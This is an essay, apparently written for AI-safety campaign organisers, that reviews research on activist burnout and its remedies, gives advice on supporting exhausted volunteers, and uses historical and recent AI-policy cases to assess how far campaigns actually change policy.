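Paul Gorski, a researcher and activist, has interviewed people from several movements who burned out. In 2015, he and Cher Chen published interviews with 14 activists who campaigned for social justice in education. According to The Society Pages' summary, these activists felt guilty about taking time for themselves, or even mentioning burnout, because their movement admired self-sacrifice. Activists of colour also encountered racism from fellow campaigners, which wore them out faster. In a second study, of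 22 social justice and human rights activists, one person called this admiration for self-sacrifice a "culture of martyrdom", according to GEO's *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*.

Conflict between campaigners came up again when Gorski and two colleagues interviewed 17 animal rights activists. Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry* mentions groups with similar goals that refused to work together because some wanted radical change and others gradual reform. AI groups are split in much the same way, and volunteers who joined to oppose AI companies may end up spending their time arguing about PauseAI US.

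*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) gives the fullest account of how burnout feels, and is based on interviews with five climate activists. Most had worked very long hours, and some had been arrested or had lived in protest camps.

They saw an emergency and too few people dealing with it, so they took on whatever needed doing. Lilly never said no to anything. People in Hazel's group boasted about how much they worked. When friends offered to take over some of Hazel's tasks, Hazel refused, having come to "define" themselves entirely by what they did. Sunny hid how bad she felt because she feared others would overwork themselves to spare her.

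Hobbies and outside friendships disappeared, which made stopping harder. When Rose missed a few months of meetings to recover, she lost touch with nearly everyone she knew. Going back would have restored her friendships but made her ill again.

Lack of progress often pushed activists who were already under stress into burnout. Beppo compared his state to a pair of scales, with conviction on one side and stress on the other. He could bear the pressure until he began to doubt that confrontational protest worked. Rose reached her limit when the authorities cleared the camp she had given a year to, and she concluded that she had thrown her life away for nothing. Sunny fainted in her bathroom at night, and the hospital found no physical cause.

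### What interviews can and can't show

Overwork, guilt and quarrels probably contribute to burnout, but these interviews can't establish that. The Austrian researchers spoke only to people who had already needed to cut back. Plenty of activists work just as hard, quarrel just as much and carry on for decades, and without interviewing them too, nobody can say what made the difference. People who left exhausted may also remember their group as harsher than it seemed at the time.

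Education, human rights and animal rights activists made similar complaints, which makes the explanation more convincing. But Gorski worked on all three studies and may have asked similar questions each time, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if different researchers had collected the complaints.

Surveys can at least include people who haven't burned out. Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues (2026), in *Burnout among disability activists in England*, gave a standard questionnaire to 134 disabled campaigners, who scored significantly higher on exhaustion than on disengagement. They were tired but still cared about the work. They mostly attributed their burnout to the barriers they faced as disabled people, not to their activism. An organiser who assumes that the campaign is always the cause may cut the tasks of a volunteer who instead needs accessible meetings.

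Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that burnout affects 50–60% of activists. That figure is uncertain because there is no list of all activists from which to draw a fair sample, and people who have burned out are more likely to answer a survey about burnout.

### Remedies for overwork

Lord and colleagues say there is little research on whether any remedy for burnout works, among activists or anyone else. The most relevant trials involve doctors, whose burnout resembles the Austrian activists' burnout in some ways, since both groups tend to see their work as a calling. In 2017, Maria Panagioti and colleagues pooled 19 controlled studies of 1,550 doctors. Changes to the organisation, such as shorter shifts or lighter workloads, reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations. Programmes that taught doctors to cope, for instance through mindfulness, reduced it by 0.18.

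This is the best argument for *bounded roles*, jobs with fixed hours and an end date. A hospital can change a rota, but a volunteer whose job shrinks from twenty hours to six may fill the other fourteen with tasks she sets herself. As Rose said, activists are their own bosses and nobody tells them when they have done enough. Somebody else therefore has to know the volunteer's limit and tell her when she exceeds it.

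The only evidence for rotation, in which people hand over a demanding job every few months, is testimony. Beppo kept going for a long time because nobody else could do his work, and he was able to leave once several others in his team did it well. Rotation would have let him leave earlier. Its drawback is that a lawmaker's aide who has got to know one volunteer has to start again with another.

Rest helps, but not for long if nothing else changes. In 2009, Jessica de Bloom and colleagues pooled seven studies of holidays and found that people felt somewhat better while away, but that the benefit faded soon after they returned to work. A group that gives a tired organiser a fortnight off should also change what her job involves before she gets back.

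Attainable goals are meant to reduce the sense of futility. Williams suggests that therapists help clients decide in advance what would count as success, such as press coverage of an event or a certain number of sign-ups. This is a sensible extension of ordinary therapy, but he argues for it rather than testing it on activists. A group may also pick goals only because they are easy. "Get Senator Diaz to meet ten constituents by March" is achievable and still matters to the bill, while "post every day" would keep people busy but give them no way to judge their progress.

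### Remedies for distress

Peer support has slightly better evidence than most emotional remedies. Some of the disability activists said solidarity with others protected them against burnout. In the Canadian survey by Sharma and colleagues, people with a stronger sense of belonging had less psychological distress, but the direct link was tiny (−0.06) and weaker than the link with psychological resilience (−0.29). Williams describes a group programme that helped isolated young adults strengthen their social ties, after which their mental health improved. None of these studies tested peer support among burnt-out campaigners, and according to the Austrian interviews, fellow activists can be a source of strain as well as comfort.

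*Climate cafés* are informal meetings, usually with a host, where people talk about how climate change makes them feel. At many, nobody has to plan or promise any action. They cost little, and people who feel alone with their fear may be relieved to meet others who share it. However, Sharma and colleagues note that researchers have done little to evaluate the theories behind them. A group that wants to try one for AI should treat it as an experiment and ask participants a week later whether they slept better or worse.

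A much older version dates from the late 1970s, when Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, began running workshops for people in despair about nuclear war and the environment. She believed that people hide such despair partly for fear of seeming weak or morbid, and that hiding it drains their energy. Participants described their despair to each other, often in pairs, and then turned to what they wanted to do about the danger. Macy published the method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* in 1983 and later adapted it to environmental problems.

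Many people say that Macy's workshops changed their lives, but their testimony can't show how they would have felt without attending. Those who found the exercises embarrassing or upsetting may not have come back. Macy's idea that buried despair drains energy is plausible, but some people cope well by not dwelling on their fears, and facilitators shouldn't press them to do otherwise.

Extinction Rebellion tried to make care part of how it worked. One of its founding principles calls for a healthy, resilient "regenerative culture". Local groups might start a meeting by asking how everyone is, send a wellbeing team to a protest, or have someone wait outside the police station with food for arrested members when they are released. The evidence for these habits is again mostly testimony. Meeting people after an arrest is worth doing anyway because it is decent, but asking how people are won't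 help much if someone who is exhausted leaves the meeting with more tasks.

Contemplative practice, such as meditation, has been studied a little more. Gorski's *Relieving Burnout and the “Martyr Syndrome” Among Social Justice Education Activists* (2015) covers activists who practised mindfulness. Lord and colleagues report that he found benefits for their mental health, but he still wanted leaders to change the culture that had worn them out. Cairns and Pihkala interviewed 13 activists for *How Western Buddhist climate activists negotiate climate emotions* (2024). Macy's ideas may have reached several of them through the wider Buddhist movement she influenced. Some used meditation to recover from burnout. But people who came to see the climate crisis as psychological at root could conclude that inner work was enough and withdraw from campaigning. Norms against expressing anger could also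 keep them from confronting anyone.

For depression and anxiety disorders, therapy has by far the strongest evidence of any remedy here, with many randomised trials supporting treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. But very few patients in those trials sought help because they feared a global catastrophe, and therapy can't bring about the policy change a campaign wants. When Rose's therapist advised her to think about her future, she replied, in effect, that there was no point in earning money in a world that was ending. It might have been better to accept that she could be right to worry and ask how the worry was affecting her daily life.

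### AI anxiety and short timelines

Therapists began to describe something similar about AI in the autumn of 2026. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, now regularly discusses fears about AI with clients, including those outside the technology industry. She told The New York Times that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, has called the feeling "techistential dread".

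These reports appeared within a few weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation, when AI was in the news every day. They show that some patients bring up AI, but not how many people are distressed or whether AI made them ill. People with long-standing anxiety may attach it to whatever is in the news, and therapists in Silicon Valley will hear about AI sooner than most. Coleman expects the number of such patients to rise exponentially, but a few therapists' impressions are too little evidence for that forecast.

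People who work on AI safety have long described the strain of having *short timelines*, their term for expecting AI to match or exceed human abilities within a few years. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't put money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Forbes reported the same year that a student named Alice Blair, worried that AI might kill her before she could graduate, had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and gone to work for an AI safety organisation.

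Neither of them was necessarily unwell. If you are convinced that the world has five years left, it makes sense to skip the pension and perhaps the degree. But both are useful if you turn out to be wrong, and the belief makes it seem reasonable to give up almost anything, including sleep, friendships and a paid job. The Austrian activists gave up similar things and had little to fall back on when the campaign failed or they couldn't continue.

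Some people in AI safety noticed this danger years ago. Anna Salamon, who has long run rationality workshops for people worried about AI, argued in a 2022 essay that anyone who calls AI an emergency should ask how long it will last before deciding what to neglect. A person can skip meals for an afternoon, but not for three years. Soares himself advised readers in 2015 not to let their mood follow how grim the world looked, since feeling terrible doesn't make anyone work better.

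Even with short timelines, a sprint is often a poor strategy. Suppose a volunteer can either campaign for 30 hours a week and burn out after six months, or campaign for 10 hours a week indefinitely. The sprint gives 780 hours in total. The steadier pace overtakes it after 18 months, so the sprint is better only if the outcome will be decided before then.

She doesn't know the deadline. If she thinks it is equally likely to be one year or five years away, the steady pace gives her an average of 1,560 hours of work before it arrives, twice as many as the sprint. These numbers are invented, and some people can work 30 hours a week for years without burning out. Work also matters more at some times than at others, so working flat out for the nine days before a vote may be sensible if everybody knows that the push ends on the tenth day.

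Short timelines can also lead to collapse by making ordinary progress look worthless. A volunteer who expects catastrophe in three years may see a bill that takes two years to pass as a defeat. In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, suggested that people who expect to fail should judge their work by how much it improves humanity's chances, however slim. This gives people a reason to continue, but no one can measure the improvement, and some readers found the essay more demoralising than helpful.

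People who expect a catastrophe by a certain date are not always relieved when the date passes without one. A volunteer who gave up her studies because she expected the world to end in 2027 may be embarrassed and without a degree in 2028. She will find it easier to admit the mistake if her group has never treated belief in a particular date as a test of loyalty.

### Where climate findings may not apply

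Several remedies for climate distress depend on features of climate change that AI lacks. Among the students Schwartz and colleagues surveyed, those who recycled and saved energy had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety. People who fear superintelligence can take few such everyday actions against it, so they may depend more on their group for a feeling of control, and lose more if they leave it.

Climate volunteers can also see some of what they achieve, such as a restored wetland. The volunteers in the British study, unlike the activists, didn't show a clear rise in climate distress. AI safety has nothing so tangible, so campaigners will have to invent the kind of goals that climate groups already have.

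Therapists treating climate distress can cite a broad scientific consensus when they tell patients that their concern is reasonable. Therapists treating distress about AI have no such consensus to cite, because experts disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. Insisting that the danger is real could worsen a patient's distress, and dismissing it could lose the patient's trust. A therapist can treat symptoms such as insomnia without taking a position on how likely catastrophe is.

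AI is also harder to avoid than climate change. A climate activist can spend a weekend without reading about the climate, but an office worker who fears AI may have to use it all day at work. Advising her to take a break from the subject helps only if she can at least turn off the news in the evening.

The finding that people can gain purpose while remaining distressed seems likely to apply to AI, because that purpose depends on friendship and useful work rather than anything specific to the climate. The dangers of unlimited work also seem likely to apply, since doctors know about them too.

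### Warning signs and what to do

The Austrian stories suggest that organisers should look for volunteers who have dropped every hobby, can't stop thinking about tasks when they lie down, take no pleasure in work they used to enjoy, or have become bitter about colleagues who do less. Long hours alone are a weaker sign, because some people are busy and happy.

Asking participants whether they feel burned out is a reasonable start. The disability activists' own ratings of their burnout, on a four-point scale, closely matched their scores on the 16-item questionnaire. But Sunny noticed only afterwards that she had done too much, and Hazel didn't want to be told that she was doing too much. Organisers should ask everyone regularly, so that nobody feels singled out, and pay attention to what participants' friends have noticed.

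Offers of help are often too vague. A tired volunteer who hears "Let me know if you need anything" has to find a task, explain it and feel guilty for handing it over, whereas she can simply say yes to "I'll ring the library and run Thursday's meeting." If she needs to stop altogether, someone should keep inviting her to meals, films and other things that involve no work, so that she doesn't lose her friends along with her role. The group can thank her publicly without praising the hours that made her ill. Beppo was thanked a great deal when he left, and it meant a lot to him.

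A volunteer coordinator shouldn't try to act as a therapist. She should encourage a volunteer to see a doctor or therapist if low mood, panic or poor sleep has lasted more than about two weeks and is interfering with work, study or eating. She should do the same for heavy drinking, and for fainting or chest pain, which can have a physical cause even in someone under obvious stress. If the volunteer is under 18, the group also needs to involve a parent or another responsible adult, unless that would put the young person at risk.

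An organiser should respond to any talk of suicide the same day. She should ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", because asking doesn't put the idea into someone's head. If the answer is yes or unclear, she should stay with the person and help them reach a crisis service by calling or texting 988 in the United States, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain. If they are in immediate danger, she should call an ambulance. She shouldn't promise to keep what they tell her secret.

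Despair about AI can make such talk easy to miss. "None of us will be here in five years" may be a forecast, a joke or a hint. In a group where people say it every week, nobody may think to ask which. Another member can ask the speaker privately afterwards, which takes only a minute.

### Redesigning one volunteer's work

Suppose Ruth, who saved the bus route, has become the local group's most capable organiser. She works full time and spends another 26 hours a week on the campaign. She answers messages at midnight, has stopped going to her choir, and snapped at Owen when he forgot to update a list. When a friend suggests she do less, she asks who else will do the work.

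Her friend takes the question literally. They write down everything Ruth does, then decide what only she can do, what others could do, and what nobody needs to do.

| Task | Hours a week now | New hours | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning new supporters | 7 | 2 | Four others share the remaining calls |
| Answering the group chat | 6 | 1 | A rota covers it, and nobody replies after 9pm |
| Reading AI news | 4 | 1 | Ruth reads one weekly summary |
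| Contact with Senator Diaz's office | 3 | 3 | Owen joins her and learns the job |
| Writing the newsletter | 3 | 0 | Someone else writes it, once every three weeks |
| Planning meetings | 3 | 1 | One committee replaces three |
| Total | 26 | 8 | |

Nine of the 18 hours Ruth gives up are cut entirely, because the group holds fewer meetings, sends fewer newsletters and stops answering messages at midnight, and because she reads less news. Half a dozen people take on the other nine. She keeps her work with Diaz's office, which she does best and enjoys, but only for six months, by which time Owen should be able to take over. He is a good choice because no one in the group is less likely to accept a form letter as an answer.

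Under the plan, some newcomers will wait three days for a call instead of one, and a few will lose interest. The new newsletter writer will probably get something wrong, and Ruth will have to resist rewriting it. If the others can't find nine hours between them, the group should make fewer calls for a while instead of quietly giving the rest back to Ruth.

Ruth and her friend agree to review the plan after six weeks. Her friend asks about her hours, but also whether she has been to choir, how she is sleeping and whether she still likes the work, because Ruth might do eight hours of official work and worry for another twenty. If her hours have fallen but she still lies awake most nights, her workload was only part of the problem, and her friend should offer to help her book a doctor's appointment.

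## Judging whether a campaign changed policy

Volunteers and donors deserve to know whether a campaign changes anything. Most groups report whatever is easiest to count, such as messages sent or lawmakers briefed. But these totals can be large even when the campaign had no influence, or when the law it supported would have passed anyway.

### From attention to enforcement

Campaigns can claim many kinds of success. The table runs from the weakest outcome to the strongest.

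| Outcome | Example | Why it may lead no further |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | The views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post | Most viewers do nothing |
| Contact with officials | ControlAI's 200,000 messages | An aide can send a form reply |
| Public statements | The 125 British signatories | Signing costs a lawmaker little |
| Debates and hearings | The Lords debates on superintelligence | They end without a decision |
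| Bills and amendments | Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence | The government controls the timetable |
| Votes | The US Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws | Opponents can try again |
| Laws | California's SB 53 | A later law can weaken it |
| Enforcement | A regulator stops an unsafe release | A company can appeal, or treat fines as a cost |

The order is only approximate, since a prime minister's statement may matter more than a backbencher's bill. Even enforcement isn't the final goal, because a state could perfectly enforce a duty to report AI accidents without making an accident less likely.

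Activity counts mostly belong in the top two rows. They measure effort, and people make more effort when a cause is already popular. In late 2004, Friends of the Earth set a target of 15,000 sign-ups by the end of 2007 for a campaign on climate law. It had about 130,000 supporters by November 2006, but that number would have been just as large if ministers had then refused to introduce the law.

### Four tests of influence

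A campaign's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing without a campaign and a 60% chance with one. If it passes, the campaign will probably take the credit, but the chance that it made the difference is only

$$\frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{0.6} \approx 17\%$$

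This assumes that the campaign couldn't have turned a win into a defeat. Nobody knows either probability in a real case, but writing down a guess for each makes exaggerated claims easier to spot.

Four tests help with the guess. A claim passes the *timing* test if the campaign came before the decision and officials changed their position afterwards. Many false claims pass, because groups tend to campaign on subjects that are about to reach a vote.

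A second test is to look for rival explanations, such as an election, an accident or a powerful ally, and ask whether any of them alone would have been enough to change the policy.

Testimony from decision-makers can help separate these causes, though politicians have reasons to flatter campaigners or ignore them. A private remark made at the time is usually better evidence than public thanks.

The strongest test is to compare a place that had a campaign with a similar place that did not, or with the same place before the campaign began. The randomised trials in New Hampshire and Michigan did this for emails and calls, but researchers cannot run such a trial on a national movement.

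Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. This is good evidence that groups can affect policy, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often they do, because it leaves out the groups that worked just as hard and achieved nothing.

### The Big Ask

The 130,000 supporters belonged to the Big Ask, a campaign for the law that became Britain's Climate Change Act 2008. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace the idea to a conversation between two Friends of the Earth staff, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams. British emissions had stopped falling, and Worthington thought a single distant target let ministers delay. They proposed a law requiring emissions to fall by at least 3% every year.

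Friends of the Earth launched the campaign in May 2005 and asked supporters to send postcards to their own MPs. About 200 postcards seemed enough to get an MP to sign a parliamentary motion for the law, so local groups worked to reach that number in as many constituencies as possible. By November 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed, including a majority in every party. The government announced a bill that month, and MPs passed the final version in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

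The campaign's own totals differ slightly. Friends of the Earth's *Big Ask* reports that nearly 200,000 people spoke to their MPs, while Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008) reports that more than 200,000 emailed, wrote to or visited theirs. Both totals work out to about 310 people per constituency over three and a half years. ControlAI's total is similar but counts messages rather than people.

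The timing supports the claim that the Big Ask campaign changed policy. Friends of the Earth had a draft bill 18 months before the government announced one, and Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary when the campaign launched, had said no new law was needed.

The testimony is also unusually good. Her successor, David Miliband, said publicly that "Friends of the Earth have played a big role in pressing the case". People heard him say something more revealing in private: "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea."

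That private remark also suggests a rival explanation, that Miliband acted because he was worried about the other parties. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to make his party look more modern, and on 1 September 2006 he appeared beside the director of Friends of the Earth to call for the bill. Within six weeks, Miliband had promised legislation. Friends of the Earth deserves some credit for Cameron's support because it had cultivated people close to him, but it didn't cause the change in Conservative leadership.

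Climate change was also getting more attention for other reasons, including Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and the Stern report on the economic cost of warming. Carter and Jacobs's *Explaining Radical Policy Change* applies the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that big changes happen when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. Friends of the Earth's clearest contribution was the proposal, and Miliband hired Worthington to help draft the bill.

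These histories aren't fully independent. Mike Childs helped run the campaign, Michael Jacobs advised Gordon Brown's Treasury at the time, and Neil Carter co-wrote both papers.

Comparisons suggest that pressure on individual MPs wouldn't have been enough alone. Friends of the Earth had already pressed MPs to support bills on home energy and road traffic, with much less success. Its sister groups tried to repeat the Big Ask across Europe during the financial crisis. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups backed a draft climate law, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election. Several other European countries passed climate laws later, though it isn't clear how much the campaigns there contributed.

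The campaign very probably shaped the content of the British climate law and led to it passing sooner. It is less certain that Britain would have had no such law without the campaign. Friends of the Earth did not win one of its main demands, binding annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because one cold winter could make the government miss them.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race drew much bigger crowds than the Big Ask, but its result was less clear. On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people gathered in New York's Central Park. Of the ten states that voted on a freeze that autumn, only Arizona rejected it.

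The House of Representatives had defeated a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202, but it passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. Later that month, it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Members could support the popular resolution without giving up the weapon. The Senate set aside its own freeze resolution in October.

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty went further than a freeze would have for those weapons. Historians disagree about whether the movement helped bring it about.

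Lawrence Wittner argues that the nuclear freeze campaign changed policy. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told him that the White House had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and perhaps to Reagan's re-election. The timing also fits. In April 1982, as the movement was growing quickly, Reagan told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you," and the next month he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons.

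Beth Fischer instead dates Reagan's main policy change to the months around the end of 1983, after a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the movement existed. Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

These explanations are partly compatible, since a president who already disliked nuclear weapons might have needed public pressure to say so. The case that the movement changed Reagan's language and hastened negotiations is fairly good, but the case that it produced the 1987 treaty is much weaker, because the treaty was signed five years after the Central Park rally and the Soviet Union had a new leader by then. The European protests are another reason for caution, because huge crowds marched against new American missiles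 in West Germany, Britain and Italy in 1983, and the missiles began to arrive that year anyway.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The largest victory that AI campaigners can point to in Congress is the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which House Republicans added to President Trump's budget bill in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, with support from White House advisers.

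The House passed the whole bill in May, before opponents had much time to organise. One Republican, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that by the time the Senate voted, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. The Teamsters union, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and AI safety groups such as Encode also objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a newspaper article against the ban.

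Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the pivotal figure. She worried that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy, and she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that the Democrat Maria Cantwell said the compromise still gave technology companies "a brand-new shield against litigation". Blackburn abandoned the deal. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) notes that by the end of the day she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove the ban, which passed before dawn on 1 July.

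The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it had been. A day before the vote, the result might have depended on a few Republicans. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban because he had little reason to defend it without Blackburn's support.

Those Republicans gave reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Cantwell's statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, mentions robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. State officials and child-safety advocates therefore have a better claim to credit for the victory than groups focused on extinction.

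### Scoring a claim of victory

Suppose members of an AI safety group phoned senators that week, and the group tells its donors, "Our calls killed the ban." The table gives scores from 0 to 2 on each test for this claim and for the more modest claim that organised opposition as a whole killed the ban.

| Test | "Organised opposition killed it" | "Our calls killed it" |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 2: opposition grew between the House and Senate votes | 2: the calls came just before the Senate vote |
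| Rival explanations | 1: some senators may have objected without any pressure | 0: governors, attorneys general, unions and parents also objected |
| Testimony | 2: Blackburn gave the same reasons as state and child-safety advocates | 0: no senator is known to have credited the calls |
| Comparison | 1: the ban passed the House before the opposition had organised | 0: nobody compared senators who got many calls with those who got few |
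| Total out of 8 | 6 | 2 |

The totals are a rough guide, because the tests aren't equally important. The formula is another way to express confidence. If the Senate had an 80% chance of removing the ban with the opposition the ban faced, but only a 20% chance with no organised opposition, the chance that the opposition made the difference would be 75%. If the 80% would have been 79% without this one group's calls, the chance that its calls were decisive would be just over 1%.

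These are guesses, but no plausible guess makes the group's claim likely. The group could honestly write, "Our members phoned their senators in the week before the ban fell, alongside a much larger coalition." This may raise less money, but it tells members that they had more allies among parents and state officials than they may have realised.

### What the states passed

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who report dangers. Encode, a safety group, was an official co-sponsor, so safety groups influenced the bill.

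The campaigners' influence on Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is less clear. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, although Scott Wiener wrote both bills and many of the same groups supported them. SB 53 left out SB 1047's mandatory audits, and Wiener based much of it on a report that Newsom had commissioned from a panel of experts after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The campaigners kept attention on the subject, but the weaker requirements and the experts' report probably explain more of why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

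Newsom's other decisions that autumn fit this explanation. He vetoed a union-backed bill that would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers. He also vetoed a bill backed by Common Sense Media that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, but signed a milder chatbot law.

Public alarm about chatbots is another possible cause of the year's laws. Trippenbach and colleagues found that American searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The alarm may have helped SB 53 in its last weeks, but Wiener had introduced the bill months earlier.

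New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 to make large AI developers plan for and report serious dangers. Parents' groups joined safety advocates in asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. She signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to weaken it. The changes brought it closer to SB 53 and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The supporters can reasonably claim to have influenced the bill, though the industry can claim some influence over its final terms.

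### What Parliament and Congress had done by December 2026

ControlAI helped to draft Alex Sobel's amendment and his bill, which shows influence over their text but not over what becomes law. Miotti claims that the group's work "led to" a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Two of its staff testified at them, so the committee evidently took the group seriously, but the hearings might have happened without ControlAI. A clerk's account of who first suggested them would be better evidence of whether the group brought them about.

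Members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). By early December, Congress still hadn't passed a law to make advanced AI development safer. In 2025 it had passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Teenage victims and their families had campaigned for that law, and they could describe harm that had already happened, which people who fear superintelligence can't do.

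Meanwhile, the executive branch had tried to undo much of what state campaigners had won. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a White House plan for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a law passed by Congress. Colorado nevertheless replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

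Campaigners may have had more effect on a federal bill still under discussion. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed regular audits of the leading AI companies and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports objections from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

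By 19 November, Trahan wanted the pair's latest bill to leave stronger state laws in place. The unions and safety groups can claim that their objections came first. But her fellow Democrats had disliked the freeze from the beginning, and they had just won control of the House, which gave her a much stronger bargaining position.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can change their behaviour without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay.

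Campaigners might see this as a response to the public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. The timing fits, since Amodei first called for a slower pace within days of the resignation. But several other pressures were also increasing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter by employees of AI companies, had gathered 1,386 signatures. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) mentions an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which could worry the company even without public protest.

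Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to look careful. It had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and a new Congress was about to consider AI laws. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a price can move for many reasons in one day. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing another kind of pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice.

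Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. His account is relevant evidence, but a chief executive has an interest in presenting a decision as voluntary. He also called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", so he still rejected PauseAI's demand. Some combination of staff, public and political pressure probably contributed to the delay, but there isn't enough evidence to credit any particular campaign.

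The delay may also slow AI progress by much less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimates that if the company kept to this plan as AI took over more of its research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

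The mathematician Olle Häggström is less impressed. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85, implying that Amodei would slow down much less than the original comparison suggested.

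A voluntary delay goes further than a statement because the company gives up time in a close race, but Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. Campaigners could ask for outside evaluators to check in January what improved during the delay and whether the company met its own standard.

### When a campaign strengthens its opponents

Campaigning can also make the desired policy less likely. The industry-backed network Leading the Future launched less than two months after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws. That November, it chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, as the first politician it would try to defeat. Safety campaigns had shown the industry that state legislators could become a problem. But the cryptocurrency industry had already shown that election spending could work, so AI companies might have copied it even without the safety campaigns.

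The nuclear freeze campaign may have had a similar effect. In March 1983, as the House prepared to debate its freeze resolution, Reagan proposed a system to shoot down incoming missiles. Some historians think he did so partly to offer frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. If so, the movement helped create an expensive weapons programme that most of its members opposed.

Weak laws are harder to judge. SB 53 gave Hochul a model for weakening the RAISE Act, but it may also have made her more willing to sign any version. Two signs that a weak law is doing harm are that officials cite it when they refuse stronger measures and that supporters stop taking part because they think they have won. The June draft in Congress posed a more direct danger because its freeze on state laws could have blocked stronger rules for three years.

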